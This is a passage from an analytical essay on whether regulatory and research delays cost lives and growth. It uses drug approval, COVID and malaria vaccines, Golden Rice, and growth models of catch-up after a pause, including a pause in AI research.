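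Peltzman used the years before 1962 to estimate how the number of new drugs depended on the size of the market. He calculated that without the law, companies would have introduced about as many drugs after 1962 as before, so he attributed the whole fall to the law. He also found little sign that it had protected patients from useless drugs, since doctors tended to stop prescribing those anyway. Overall, he thought the law cost patients about as much as a 5–10% tax on their medicines.

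The main weakness of this comparison is that other things changed at the same time. Thalidomide made doctors and companies more cautious everywhere, and chemists may already have found many of the easier drugs. Economists later checked the comparison against Britain, which did not adopt the American law. During the 1960s, the number of new drugs per dollar of research fell about sixfold in the United States and about threefold in Britain. The American law probably made drug development much less productive, but it does not explain the whole decline.

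Other critics compared when the same drugs went on sale in different countries. The pharmacologist William Wardell called the American delay a *drug lag*. Beta-blockers, which reduce the strain on the heart, are the best-known example. European doctors were using several of them by the early 1970s, but the FDA did not approve one for preventing second heart attacks until 1981. The critics' review attributes tens of thousands of deaths to the delay. It also cites a 1985 estimate that each decade the FDA's slowness caused 21,000 to 120,000 deaths, while its greater strictness saved 5,000 to 10,000 lives.

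This estimate at least includes both the harms and the benefits of delay, but its range is wide, and the number of lives saved is especially hard to know. A 1977 essay available from the Cato Institute said there was "no obvious way to decide who is right", because neither the risks nor the benefits of a drug can be known precisely. The lag did not last. In 1992 Congress let the FDA charge companies fees to pay for more reviewers, and most new drugs now reach American patients first.

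### COVID-19 vaccines

Chinese scientists published the genome of the COVID-19 virus in January 2020, and Moderna had designed its vaccine within days. That December, Britain authorised the Pfizer-BioNTech vaccine, the first to have completed a large trial. No earlier vaccine had been developed nearly as fast, but well over a million people died while the trials were going on.

Oliver Watson and colleagues at Imperial College London estimated in 2022 that Covid-19 vaccines prevented 19.8 million deaths in their first year of use. They fitted a model of the epidemic to data from 185 countries and territories, then ran it again without vaccines. They also estimated that nearly 600,000 more people would have lived if every country had met the World Health Organization's target of vaccinating 40% of its population by the end of 2021.

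The 600,000 deaths resulted from slow distribution rather than regulatory caution. Regulators had already approved the vaccines, but poor countries were waiting for doses that rich countries had bought. The estimate assumes that people would have behaved the same way without vaccines, though many would probably have stayed home more as deaths rose.

It is harder to say how many lives an earlier approval would have saved. We cannot estimate the lives lost to a month's delay by dividing 19.8 million by twelve, because companies had made only tens of millions of doses by the end of 2020. If 25 million elderly people had received both doses a month sooner, and one in a thousand of them would otherwise have died of COVID-19 in that month, earlier approval would have saved at most 25,000 people. With ten times as many doses ready, it could have saved up to 250,000, so the number of lives lost to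 slow approval depends heavily on how early factories start production.

In March 2020 Nir Eyal, Marc Lipsitch and Peter Smith proposed shortening Covid-19 vaccine trials by deliberately infecting volunteers. In an ordinary trial, researchers vaccinate thousands of people and wait for some of them to catch the disease. Pfizer's enrolled about 44,000 people and counted 170 cases before its final analysis. In a *human challenge trial*, researchers infect a much smaller number of vaccinated and unvaccinated volunteers, and can see within weeks whether the vaccine works. Eyal and his colleagues argued that this might bring approval forward by months, and that young, healthy adults could reasonably accept the risk, as living kidney donors accept theirs. Tens of thousands of people offered to take part.

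Opponents answered that doctors had no reliable treatment if a volunteer became gravely ill, and that a vaccine that worked in healthy 25-year-olds might not work in 80-year-olds. Regulators would still have needed safety data from thousands of people. Researchers also had to start by growing a suitable strain of the virus and finding a dose that would infect people. British researchers infected their first volunteers in March 2021, after ordinary trials had shown that several vaccines worked. Of the 36 volunteers, 18 became infected and none became seriously ill.

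Supporters of challenge trials can fairly reply that the British study started late because so few institutions would support one in the spring of 2020. But the virus was spreading so fast that ordinary trials gave an answer within about four months, so challenge trials might have saved only a few weeks. They would save much more time with a disease that is spreading slowly.

### The malaria vaccine

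The malaria vaccine RTS,S had a much longer wait. Researchers finished a large trial in seven African countries in 2014, and the European Medicines Agency gave a favourable opinion in 2015. The World Health Organization (WHO) then asked for pilot programmes because the trial had raised safety questions. Vaccinated children had more cases of meningitis than the others, and there were more deaths among vaccinated girls. Officials also doubted that parents would bring their children back for all four doses.

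For the RTS,S malaria vaccine pilots, researchers divided parts of Ghana, Kenya and Malawi into 158 areas, each with about 4,000 births a year, according to CIDRAP's *RTS,S malaria vaccine averted 1 in 8 deaths among eligible kids*. Half the areas, chosen at random, introduced the vaccine in 2019, and the rest introduced it later. The random assignment makes this a better comparison than any in the history of American drug law.

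The WHO recommended the malaria vaccine in October 2021, after two years of pilots. By then, deaths from all causes had fallen by 9% and hospital admissions for severe malaria by 32%, according to CIDRAP's *In real-world study, malaria vaccine effectiveness matches clinical trials*. Fears about meningitis and girls' deaths had proved unfounded.

Victor Mwapasa and colleagues published the full four-year results in The Lancet in May 2026 (summarised by Medical Brief). Among children old enough to have had three doses during the programme, 5,576 died in the vaccine areas and 6,152 in the areas where the vaccine was delayed. But among children who were not eligible, more died in the vaccine areas (7,534, against 7,044), which suggests that children there already faced a slightly higher risk of death. If that extra risk applied equally to eligible children, about 6,580 would have died there without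 the vaccine. The researchers adjusted for this more carefully and estimated a 13% reduction in deaths, with a likely range of 3% to 23%.

If the vaccine had worked equally well in the areas that waited for it so they could serve as a comparison, it would have prevented about 800 of the 6,152 deaths there (13%). The number across the rest of Africa was certainly much larger, but how much larger depends on how many doses could have been supplied. In 2023, when the vaccine was ready for wider use, there were only 18 million doses to share among twelve countries over the next two years or so.

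The pilots are easy to defend because they saved lives in half the areas and answered questions that only wide use could answer. *Major study confirms impact of the malaria vaccine* (Joi, 2026) reports that deaths fell even though only 71% of children received three doses and 40% received the fourth, which eased fears that the vaccine would fail without high coverage. The study did not measure how much each dose helps, but the London School of Hygiene and Tropical Medicine (LSHTM) says researchers have examined that separately. The years from 2015 to 2019 are harder to defend, because officials spent them arranging money and permissions while children went without the vaccine and researchers learned almost nothing more about its safety.

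### Golden Rice

Rice grains contain no beta-carotene, which the body turns into vitamin A. In 1999 scientists produced Golden Rice, a genetically modified rice whose grains are yellow because they contain beta-carotene. They hoped it would help children who eat mostly rice. Vitamin A deficiency blinds 250,000 to 500,000 children each year, and more than half of them die within a year of losing their sight.

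The best-known estimate of the harm from delaying Golden Rice comes from Wesseler and Zilberman (2014). *The economic power of the Golden Rice opposition* assumes that farmers in India could have begun growing the rice in 2002. Earlier research had estimated that vitamin A deficiency in India took about 2.3 million years of healthy life a year and killed about 71,600 young children annually. Under pessimistic assumptions, Golden Rice would have prevented about 204,000 of those lost years annually, or 9%. Over ten years that comes to about two million. After discounting at 3% a year, Wesseler and Zilberman arrived at their widely quoted figure of 1.4 million "life years".

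These are years of healthy life, so they include illness and disability as well as early death. About three quarters of the total comes from death, blindness and scarring of the eye, which are irreversible. The rest comes from illnesses that better nutrition can cure, such as measles and diarrhoea.

Wesseler and Zilberman also estimated how much harm the Indian government must have feared from the rice to justify the delay. They assumed that the government expected to wait ten years to learn whether its fears were justified, and that it saw an even chance that they were. The feared harm would then have to be worth at least $1.7 billion, about 85 times the cost of introducing the rice. In their model, waiting becomes more attractive when an answer seems close, so opponents benefit from raising new objections just before a decision. But the $1.7 billion is calculated from the length of the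 delay, and if the rice was delayed because breeders were not ready, the government may not have feared that much harm.

The year 2002 is the weakest point in the estimate. The anthropologist Glenn Davis Stone and the rice researcher Dominic Glover call the idea that Golden Rice was ready by then "silly", as WashU's *No clear path for Golden Rice to reach consumers* (2020) reports. Plant breeders still had to cross the new genes into varieties that farmers wanted to grow. In a statement on the website of the Philippine Rice Research Institute, or PhilRice (2014), the International Rice Research Institute reported that field trials in 2012 and 2013 had produced enough beta-carotene but, on average, less rice than local varieties. The institute turned to other versions of the rice and warned of further delay. (Vandals had also destroyed one of the trial sites.)

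Wesseler and Zilberman (2016), in *Golden Rice*, reply that experienced breeders had expected golden rice to be ready in 2002 and that regulation slowed the breeding too. Each insertion of the genes into the rice needed its own approval, which was so expensive that developers worked on one version at a time. If they could have tested many at once, they might have found a productive one much earlier. This is plausible, but it means that we can't simply divide the delay into years caused by breeding and years caused by regulation. Each year we attribute to ordinary breeding problems reduces the estimated health loss from regulation by about 204,000 healthy years.

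People also disagree about how well the rice works. Wesseler and Zilberman relied partly on a trial in which Chinese schoolchildren absorbed its beta-carotene as well as pure beta-carotene in oil. The journal retracted that study in 2015 because of problems with ethical review and consent, though it did not find that the data were false. Stone and Glover doubt that the result would hold for badly undernourished children, according to WashU's *Genetically modified Golden Rice falls short on lifesaving promises*. Capsules and fortified food also provide vitamin A, and deficiency has become less common in the Philippines without Golden Rice. Wesseler and Zilberman answer that deficiency remains common in South Asia and sub-Saharan Africa, where these alternatives have been available for years.

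The most recent delay has a clearer cause, a court ruling. PhilRice applied for field trials of a new version of the rice in February 2017, according to the Philippine Court of Appeals, and registered the variety in 2022. In April 2024 the court revoked the permit and halted commercial growing, citing a lack of "full scientific certainty" about the rice's effects, as Bautista reported in the Inquirer. The Rio Declaration uses the same phrase but does not require such certainty before a product can be used. PhilRice asked the Supreme Court to overturn the ruling. Manila Bulletin's *Philippines' genetically engineered crops development in limbo* (2025) reports that in December 2025 the ban was still in force while the Supreme Court reviewed the case, and that even government projects to support the rice had stopped. Philippine farmers meanwhile grow genetically modified maize on 741,000 hectares.

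### Why these figures lean against delay

People study the delay to a product because they now know, or strongly believe, that it works. Estimates of the harm from delay therefore include the good products that caution held back but leave out the useless or harmful ones that it stopped.

Suppose a rule delays 20 drugs by a year. Fifteen each save 1,000 lives a year, four do nothing, and one would have killed 20,000 people before anyone noticed. The rule saves a net 5,000 lives, but a historian who looks only at the fifteen successful drugs will conclude that it killed 15,000 people.

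Before testing is finished, harmful drugs can look like beneficial ones. In the 1980s many American doctors gave encainide or flecainide, which suppress irregular heartbeats, to patients who had survived a heart attack. They had good reason to think the drugs saved lives, since patients with irregular heartbeats were more likely to die. But when researchers ran a large trial, 63 of the 755 patients on these drugs died, compared with 26 of the 743 on a placebo. Anyone who had estimated the harm from withholding the drugs a few years earlier would have wrongly assumed that they saved lives.

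Wildavsky's point about unseen victims also applies to the people a blocked drug would have killed, who are as hard to identify as those it would have saved. Thalidomide is a rare exception because it went on sale in some countries and not in others.

### Weighing both errors in advance

One way to avoid this bias is to judge a rule by its results across all the drugs it will apply to, before anyone knows which of them work. *Is the FDA Too Conservative or Too Aggressive?* (Montazerhodjat and Lo, 2015) does this for the statistical test that a new drug has to pass. Under the usual standard, a drug with no effect has a 2.5% chance of passing by luck. A stricter standard lets through fewer ineffective drugs but rejects more effective ones.

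If a regulator approves a useless drug, patients suffer its side effects for nothing. If it rejects a useful drug, patients go on suffering from the disease. For a trial of a given size, the regulator does the least harm on average by approving a drug when

*L* > (*U* ÷ *M*) × ((1 − *p*) ÷ *p*)

Here *L* is how many times more likely the trial's result is if the drug works than if it doesn't, *U* is the harm of approving a useless drug, *M* is the harm of missing a useful one, and *p* is the chance before the trial that the drug works.

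The table shows the best standard for a trial under different views of the two harms. The trial would pass 80% of useful drugs at the usual 2.5% standard, and half of all drugs tested are assumed to be useful.

| Harm of missing a useful drug, compared with approving a useless one | Useless drugs that should pass | Useful drugs that fail as a result |
|---|---|---|
| Ten times as great | 28% | 1% |
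| Five times as great | 20% | 2% |
| Equal | 8% | 8% |
| One fifth as great | 2.4% | 20% |
| One tenth as great | 1.3% | 28% |

In this example, the usual standard makes sense only if approving a useless drug is about five times as bad as missing a useful one, which is a strange assumption for a disease that kills nearly everyone who has it.

Montazerhodjat and Lo estimated the two harms from data on how much death and disability each disease causes in the United States, and also let the trial size vary. For pancreatic cancer, which is usually fatal and has few treatments, they found that 27.9% of useless drugs would pass under the best standard. In their 2019 version with Leah Isakov, the figure is between 23.9% and 27.8%. For prostate cancer, which kills a much smaller share of patients, it is between 1.2% and 1.5%, which is stricter than the FDA's usual standard.

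So the FDA may be too cautious about some diseases and not cautious enough about others, which a study of delayed successes could not show. The exact percentages are less certain because they assume that half of all drugs tested work and leave out some effects of a looser standard. For example, if more than a quarter of useless drugs for pancreatic cancer reached the market, doctors would find it harder to tell which treatments help, and companies might put less effort into finding better ones.

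### Late products, lost products and the worst case

Most of these products eventually arrived. American patients got beta-blockers, and 25 African countries now include malaria vaccines in their routine programmes. The deaths in the meantime, many thousands in some cases, are irreversible, but later patients could still use the products.

Companies may never develop Peltzman's missing drugs if they expect approval to cost too much, and patients then go without them every year instead of for a few years. This could be the largest harm from strict regulation, and it is the hardest to measure because nobody knows what the drugs would have been. Golden Rice is between a temporary delay and a permanent loss. Breeders still have the seed, so a court or a government could allow it tomorrow, but scientists first made it a quarter of a century ago. As with nuclear power, it is unclear whether the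 halt will ever end.

Although accelerationists can reasonably cite these cases to show that caution sometimes kills a great many people, the cases don't show that caution about AI would do more harm than good, because the worst that could have happened in each was limited. A bad vaccine can kill many people, but doctors notice the deaths and stop using it.

That no technology has wiped out humanity so far is also weak evidence that new ones are safe. Suppose people had introduced a thousand major technologies, each with a 0.3% chance of killing everyone. They would have had a 5% chance of surviving them all, so even a thousand successes would not firmly rule out a risk of that size. With eight billion people alive, a 0.3% risk means 24 million deaths on average, far more than the FDA's harshest critics attribute to it. And if one of those technologies had killed everyone, nobody would be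 left to study the record. The record also gives no reason to think that AI is dangerous, so evidence for that has to come from AI itself.

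## Whether a delay shifts the growth path or lowers it for good

The malaria vaccine and Golden Rice are single products, so when either is delayed, people lose only the benefits of that product. A pause in AI, or a rule that slowed research in general, could also delay later inventions that build on the ones held up. How much people would lose depends on whether research later catches up to where it would have been without the delay.

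### Four paths after a lost year

Picture a graph with years along the bottom and average income up the side, on a scale where every doubling takes up the same height. An economy that grows at a steady 1.5% a year is a straight line sloping upwards. Now suppose that all research stops for a year and then resumes. Income stays flat for that year, so a second line branches off from the first and ends the year 1.5% below it. After that it could do one of four things:

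- rise more steeply than the first line until the two meet (full catch-up)
- follow the first line's course exactly one year late (a fixed shift)
- stay the same percentage below the first line for ever (a permanently lower level)
- rise less steeply from then on, so that the lines draw further and further apart (a permanently lower growth rate).

The third is a *level effect* and the fourth a *growth effect*.

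If an economy grows steadily at 1.5% a year, a one-year delay looks the same as a permanently lower level of income, because the delayed economy is always 1.5% poorer than it would have been. The two differ once growth changes. If income eventually stops rising, the delayed economy still reaches the same income, just as the therapy that arrives in 2031 saves as many patients a year as it would have without the delay. If growth speeds up, a one-year delay leaves the economy more than 1.5% poorer.

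The area between the two lines is what people lose. We can measure it in years of output by adding up each year's percentage loss, so an economy that is 1% poorer for ten years loses a tenth of a year's output.

| After the year without research | Output lost in 100 years | Output lost in 500 years |
|---|---|---|
| The gap closes by 4.5% of its size each year | 0.3 years | 0.3 years |
| Income runs a year late | 1.5 years | 7.5 years |
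| Income stays 1.5% lower | 1.5 years | 7.5 years |
| Growth also falls from 1.5% to 1.4% for good | 6.3 years | 112 years |

Even if the economy fully catches up to the path it would have followed without the delay, people don't recover what they lost before then. Once it catches up, they are as rich as they would have been, but no richer, so no later gain makes up for the earlier loss.

### How research makes up lost ground

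Economists often describe the growth of technology with the equation

d*A*/d*t* = θ · *S*^λ · *A*^φ

Here *A* is the level of technology, d*A*/d*t* is how much it rises in a year, and *S* is the number of researchers. The constant θ measures how productive research is in general. The exponent λ measures how much extra researchers add. If λ is 1, twice as many researchers make twice as many discoveries, and if it is lower, some of them duplicate each other's work. The exponent φ measures how existing knowledge affects new research. It is positive if past discoveries help researchers make new ones, as calculus helps physicists, and negative if past discoveries make new ones harder because people have already found the easy ideas.

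Dividing both sides by *A* gives the growth rate of technology:

*g* = θ · *S*^λ ÷ *A*^(1 − φ)

In Paul Romer's 1990 model, φ equals 1, so the term with *A* disappears and growth depends only on the number of researchers. After a lost year, the economy grows at the same rate as it would have without the delay, but from a lower base, so it never closes the gap.

Charles Jones, an economist at Stanford University, argues that φ is below 1. If he is right, an economy with less technology grows faster, because its researchers still have easier ideas to find. When technology is 1% behind, its growth rate rises by about (1 − φ)% of the usual rate, *g*. The gap therefore shrinks each year by a fraction (1 − φ)*g* of its size.

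With *g* = 1.5% and 1 − φ = 3, the gap closes at a rate of 4.5% a year. It starts at 1.5% and halves in about 15 years (0.693 ÷ 0.045). The total loss is 0.015 ÷ 0.045, or a third of a year's output. If φ were 1, the gap would stay at 1.5%, and the loss would reach 1.5 years' output after a century and keep growing.

In the long run, each year of lost research reduces total output by 1 ÷ (1 − φ) years' worth, whatever the economy's growth rate. A faster-growing economy falls further behind in the lost year but also catches up faster.

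Tom Davidson (2022), in *Social Returns to Productivity Growth*, a report for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving), explains the same effect for research that comes early. Extra research now "steals" easy ideas from later researchers, who must then look for harder ones. The benefit, as a percentage of income, shrinks towards zero. (The gap in dollars may still grow, if φ is above zero, because the economy is growing too.)

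### Whether the researchers wait too

Benjamin Jones and Lawrence Summers use a similar thought experiment but reach a different result in *A Calculation of the Social Returns to Innovation* (2022). They imagine that all innovation stops for a year and then resumes with exactly the same projects. The economy reaches every later level of productivity one year late and never catches up.

The two results differ because the number of researchers keeps growing during the pause in the catch-up example, so when work resumes, more people are looking for the next idea than would have been a year earlier. In the other experiment, the research effort itself runs a year late, and the economy doesn't return to its old path. A pause would be closer to the first case if it stopped only experiments while universities went on training scientists, and closer to the second if it also stopped the training and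 the building of laboratories.

A single country can also catch up by copying. Jones (2022), in *The Past and Future of Economic Growth*, points out that growth in Luxembourg and Singapore does not depend only on ideas from their own researchers, since nearly all countries eventually use ideas from the rest of the world. If one country paused while others carried on, it could adopt much of what they had found.

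Jones and Summers value the loss from a missing year at *g* ÷ *r*, where *g* is the growth rate of income per person and *r* is the discount rate. US income per person grows by about 1.8% a year, so at a discount rate of 5% the loss is 36% of a year's income. The country spends about 2.7% of its income on research and development, so the benefit is about 13 times the cost. If the income gap left by the missing year closed at the rate (1 − φ)*g*, with 1 − φ = 3, the loss would be 17% of a year's income, still about six times the cost. At a 5% discount rate, the loss from a permanent gap is therefore only about twice the loss from one that closes at this rate, because discounting gives little weight to the distant future.

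### How quickly ideas get harder to find

The best evidence on φ comes from *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (Bloom, Jones and colleagues, 2020). If φ were 1, growth should speed up as the number of researchers rises. In the United States, research effort has risen many times over since the 1930s, while productivity growth has held steady or fallen. If λ = 1, these trends fit a φ of about −2.

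For example, the number of transistors on a computer chip doubled about every two years from the 1970s to the 2010s, or about 35% a year. The number of researchers working on chips doubled about every ten years, or 7% a year, and by the end of the period each doubling of the transistor count took 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s. For growth to stay steady, the rise in researchers must exactly offset the growing difficulty, so 1 − φ is 7 ÷ 35, or 0.2. Bloom and his colleagues found values of around 6 or 7 for maize and soybeans.

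The table shows the effect of a lost year of research if each of these values applied to the whole economy and the economy grew at 1.5% a year.

| 1 − φ | Where the value comes from | Time for the gap to halve | Output lost in the first century | Output lost in total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Romer's model | Never | 1.5 years | No limit |
| 0.2 | Computer chips | 230 years | 1.3 years | 5 years |
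| 2.4 | Davidson's value for the US economy | 19 years | 0.4 years | 0.4 years |
| 3 | US economy, with λ = 1 | 15 years | 0.3 years | 0.3 years |
| 7 | Maize and soybeans | 7 years | 0.1 years | 0.1 years |

Davidson's value is lower because he assumes that researchers duplicate some of each other's work (λ = 0.75). In his model, new ideas become about five times as hard to find each time productivity doubles.

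These estimates depend on an accurate count of researchers. Jones notes that official figures leave out much of the work that produces new ideas, such as starting a company, and that most recorded research is in manufacturing, which employs under a tenth of American workers. If companies have only started recording research they always did, the real increase in research is smaller than it looks, and an economy would catch up more slowly than the table suggests. Even so, Bloom and his colleagues found ideas getting harder to find in almost every case they studied, and only a very large error would bring 1 − φ for the whole economy down to zero.

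Growth also may not return smoothly to the old path. *From Balanced Growth to Innovation Cycles* (2026) presents a model of this family in which innovation itself can become unstable, so that growth moves in cycles.

### When the delay never stops

Many rules slow research a little for as long as they are in force, as Peltzman believed the 1962 drug law did. Suppose a rule permanently reduces the number of researchers by 10%. If φ is 1, growth falls from 1.5% to 1.35% for good. After a century people are 14% poorer than they would have been, and they fall further behind every year.

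If 1 − φ is 3 and λ is 1, growth also drops to 1.35% at first. But as technology falls behind its original path, the remaining researchers have easier ideas to find, and growth returns to 1.5%. In the long run technology is 3.5% lower than it would have been (0.9 to the power of one third is 0.965), which is a level effect. With the value of 1 − φ for computer chips, the eventual loss would be 41%, though it would take centuries to appear in full.

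In Jones's theory, nearly every policy affects only the level of income in the long run, not its growth rate. Any number of people can use an idea at once, so average income depends on the total number of ideas people have found. That total depends on the number of researchers, which can't grow faster than the population forever, so lasting income growth comes from population growth.

But a level effect can be very large and take decades to reach its full size. Income per person in the United States has grown by about 2% a year since 1950, and Jones attributes only 0.3 percentage points of this to population growth. The rest came from changes that cannot go on for ever, such as longer schooling, a rising share of people in research and less discrimination in who gets which job. Blocking all of these changes in 1950 would have caused only level effects, but Americans today would be far poorer.

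### A trillion dollars for a tenth of a percentage point

In *A little progress is worth a trillion dollars* (2026), Matt Clancy, an economist at Coefficient Giving, estimates how much a little extra progress is worth. He supposes that US income per person grows by 2.1% for one year instead of the usual 2%, and then goes back to 2%.

Income per person is about $90,000, so an extra 0.1% is $90 a year, or $30.6 billion a year for 340 million Americans. The average American is about 40 and has 25 working years left, which brings the total to $765 billion. Clancy also counts gains in health. American life expectancy has long risen by about 0.1 years each year, so one year of 5% faster progress adds 0.005 years, or 1.8 days, per person. At $282,000 for a year of life, the lowest of the US health department's values, this is worth $1,410 a person, or $479 billion in all. The income and health gains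 total about $1.2 trillion, and a fuller model with discounting and future generations gives the same figure.

Clancy compares the economy to a runner who sprints briefly. If φ equals 1, the runner returns to her old pace but stays ahead of where she would have been. If φ is about −2, the sprint tires her and she gradually loses her lead, because the economy has used up some of the easy ideas.

If the gap shrinks by 4.5% a year, 25 years of extra income is worth about as much as 15 years at the full $90, or $460 billion. The health gain might shrink more, because a 40-year-old benefits from better medicine mostly in old age. After 40 years only about a sixth of the gap would remain, so the health gain might be worth about $80 billion. The total falls to roughly $540 billion, which is less than half of Clancy's figure but still large for a tenth of a percentage point.

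Clancy writes that the model behind the accompanying web tool, *What is progress worth?*, can distinguish lasting boosts from temporary ones, but that the public controls don't offer this choice. Clancy thinks such choices don't change the main conclusion that even modest accelerations are worth a great deal, and the recalculation supports this.

A year with no progress would lose 20 times what Clancy's small boost gains, or about $24 trillion for Americans if the loss persists and $11 trillion if it fades. Neither figure subtracts any harm that the missing technology might have done.

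### If AI does the research

So far, people have done the research, and their number has kept rising during a pause. The number of AI researchers depends on chips and software, which are themselves products of technology. Take the extreme case in which AI does all the research and the number of AI researchers rises in proportion to technology. We can then replace *S* with *A* in the equation:

d*A*/d*t* = θ · *A*^(λ + φ)

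Growth accelerates if λ + φ is above 1, because each advance speeds up the next by more than enough to offset the growing difficulty, and slows if the sum is below 1. With λ = 1, the sum is −1 using the value of φ for the whole economy (−2) and 1.8 using the value for chips (0.8). Whether growth accelerates therefore depends heavily on whether AI research is more like chip research or like research across the whole economy. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026), which studies AI that improves AI, lists measuring the condition for self-sustaining acceleration across the economy as future work.

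In this case, a one-year pause makes everything exactly one year late, whatever path growth takes. Technology doesn't catch up to its old path, because the pause also delays growth in the number of researchers. People who expect AI to take over research should therefore expect less catch-up after a pause than the history of human research suggests.

They should also expect a year's delay to matter more. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) applies the same equation to a decade of rapidly growing AI research. Productivity ends the decade about 50 times higher, a rise that would otherwise take more than 300 years. If income rose by as much and then levelled off, a year's delay would mean one more year at today's level and one fewer at 50 times that level. The loss would be about 49 years of income at today's level.

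That figure exaggerates the loss in well-being, since extra money matters less to people who are already rich. Davidson assumes that a given percentage rise in income benefits a person equally at any income. On that assumption, a year without a fifty-fold rise is about as bad as 40 years without a 10% rise. That is still far worse than losing a third of a year's output, as people would in the ordinary case.

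This growth could not continue for ever. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) describes growth that accelerates as AI takes over, then settles at a steady rate set by the minimum time each generation of AI needs to produce the next, and finally stops at an upper limit on technology. If there is such a limit, a society that starts a year late still reaches it. As with the therapy, the delay is then a large loss for the people alive at the time but no loss for those who come after.

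AI may also do much less. Jones (2023) observes in *The Outlook for Long-Term Economic Growth* that steam engines, electricity and semiconductors each automated much work, yet US growth stayed at about 2%. He suggests that AI might be the latest invention to keep growth from slowing. Jones wrote when AI systems did hardly any research of their own, but his point about bottlenecks still applies. If some step in research must wait for people or slow experiments, automating the other steps speeds up the whole process less than one would expect.

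Delaying AI does the most harm in the scenario where AI is most powerful. Davidson accepts that faster research today could be worth much more if it led to such AI sooner. But he reports that, in this scenario, Open Philanthropy saw a stronger case for reducing the AI's risks than for speeding up its arrival.

### Whether the end comes sooner too

Each of these calculations counts an earlier arrival as a gain. Ord challenges this in *On the Value of Advancing Progress* (2024), an essay for the research organisation Forethought. He imagines all progress, moral and political as well as scientific, happening a year earlier. Whether this would be good depends on what eventually ends humanity.

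If humanity ends on a fixed date, perhaps because the Sun burns out or an asteroid strikes, advancing all progress by a year replaces a year at today's level with what may be a much better one at the end. But humanity might end through something it does itself, such as inventing a weapon that destroys it. Advancing all progress by a year would then bring that invention forward by a year too, and people would live through the same history minus one year at today's level. Ord compares this to skipping a good early track on an album that keeps improving, which gets you to the best songs sooner but means you hear one fewer song.

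Suppose that a year of life at today's level is worth 1 and that the final year would be worth 10. Advancing all progress by a year gains 9 if the end date is fixed and loses 1 if the end also comes a year earlier. A delay of a year does the opposite, losing 9 or gaining 1. It is therefore worthwhile on average only if the chance that the end date is fixed is below 10%. If the final year would be worth only 1.5, that threshold rises to two thirds. Ord does not try to say which kind of ending is more likely, but he complains that historians and economists who praise progress rarely ask whether it would bring the end forward.

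The argument assumes that the shift lasts until the end. If research catches up after a pause, the pause barely delays distant inventions. If the gap shrinks by 4.5% a year, a one-year pause now would postpone a deadly invention due in five years by almost ten months, but one due in 60 years by less than four weeks. In his chapter on humanity's trajectory, Ord agrees that if an advance fades before the end, it no longer matters which kind of ending we face. Catch-up therefore reduces both the harm a pause does and the time by which it postpones a disaster. If a pause left AI research a full year behind, with no catch-up, neither effect would shrink.

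Ord's simple case also assumes that when a society advances sooner, all its dangers arrive sooner too. If the danger is a state risk, as in Trammell and Aschenbrenner's model, advancing sooner avoids some of it. Ord allows for this, but says it would be a different argument for progress, based on a longer future rather than a better one, and that someone would have to show it was true.

A discount rate can make a loss from earlier progress look like a gain. Suppose the value of a year of life grows by 2% a year for 200 years, until humanity destroys itself. Without discounting, advancing everything by a year, including the end, loses one year at today's level. With a discount rate of 3%, the same change appears to gain the equivalent of 1.6 years at today's level, because every later benefit arrives a year sooner and so counts for 3% more. The missing year at the end is so far off that it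 hardly counts. Ord finds this defence of progress troubling because it amounts to "robbing tomorrow to pay for today". People alive now may see it differently, since a patient who needs a cure this year has a reason to want it sooner that doesn't depend on discounting the far future.

No one can really advance all progress at once, and Ord thinks the choice of what to speed up could matter much more than a year's difference in overall timing. If advancing everything would be bad but advancing some parts would be good, advancing the other parts must be worse than advancing everything. He suggests this might be a reason to speed up moral and institutional progress, and perhaps even to delay some technology.

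None of this supports giving up progress. Ord compares one path with the same path shifted a year earlier, and he says that progress may still be better than stasis even if it eventually destroys us. If the value of a year in some society rose steadily from 1 to 10 over a thousand years and the society then destroyed itself, its whole history would be worth 5,500. A society that stayed at 1 would have to survive for 5,500 years to do as well, while still exposed to whatever dangers it already had.

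## Whether lost years of growth and research have been made up

In the growth equation, how far research catches up after a lost year depends on how quickly ideas get harder to find. Economists have also measured what happened after wars, financial crises, a pandemic and budget cuts interrupted growth or research.

### Recessions that left scars

Cerra and Saxena (2008), in *Growth Dynamics*, found that countries never made up the output they lost after a financial crisis. They used data from 190 countries to estimate how growth responded in the years after a crisis, then added up the responses to see how far output stayed below its old path. Growth returned to its usual rate but did not rise above it. Economists had previously thought of a recession as a temporary dip, followed by unusually fast growth that brought output back to its trend.

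In *The Economic Scars of Crises and Recessions* (2018), Cerra and Saxena put the lasting loss at 5% of output after a balance-of-payments crisis (when a country runs short of foreign currency), 10% after a banking crisis and 15% when the two happen together. For a country that normally grows at 2% a year, a permanent 10% loss equals about five years of growth. Cerra and Saxena have since found that ordinary recessions cause permanent losses too.

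Economists call it *hysteresis* when a temporary shock does permanent damage. Interest in the idea revived after the 2008 financial crisis. *Hysteresis and Business Cycles* (Cerra, Fatás and Saxena, 2023) notes that output in advanced economies stayed far below its earlier trend for more than a decade.

Teulings and Zubanov (2010), in *Is Economic Recovery a Myth?*, objected that the 2008 method can give wrong answers if its statistical model of growth is slightly inaccurate. They instead estimated the effect on output separately for each year after a crisis, using data from 99 countries from 1974 to 2001. They still found that an average banking crisis lowered output by about 10%, with little sign of recovery.

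Measuring the loss requires an estimate of where output would have been without the crisis. Extending a trend from a few boom years exaggerates the loss, though Cerra and Saxena report that countries do not usually boom before a crisis. Redrawing the trend through the bad years understates it. After 2008, official estimates of what the US economy could produce fell until they matched actual output, which made the economy look as if it had recovered.

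These studies support either a permanently lower level of income or a fixed shift, which look the same while growth is steady. They are weaker evidence about technology, because a banking crisis does not make engineers forget what they know, and researchers in other countries go on inventing. Much of the loss probably comes from factories that companies did not build and from workers who lost their jobs and then their skills. Slow catch-up would also be easy to miss. If a 10% gap closed by 4.5% of its size each year, as in the earlier example with 1 − φ = 3, the gap would still be more than 6% after ten years.

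### Bombed cities

Countries seem to recover better from physical destruction than from a banking crisis. Cerra and Saxena found a partial rebound after civil wars but no significant one after financial crises, even though wars do at least as much damage at first. *Price of War* (2026) estimates that output falls by almost 10% in a country where a war of average intensity is fought.

Davis and Weinstein (2002), in *Bones, Bombs, and Break Points*, compared how Japanese cities grew after the Allied bombing of the Second World War, which destroyed much of some cities and hardly touched others. The bombed cities took only about two decades to return to their prewar population trends. In a later study of 114 cities and eight manufacturing industries, Davis and Weinstein found that cities typically also regained their share of the country's manufacturing, and even the particular industries they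 had before. Broadstreet's *Legacies of Wartime Destruction* reports a similar recovery in West German cities, but not in East German ones.

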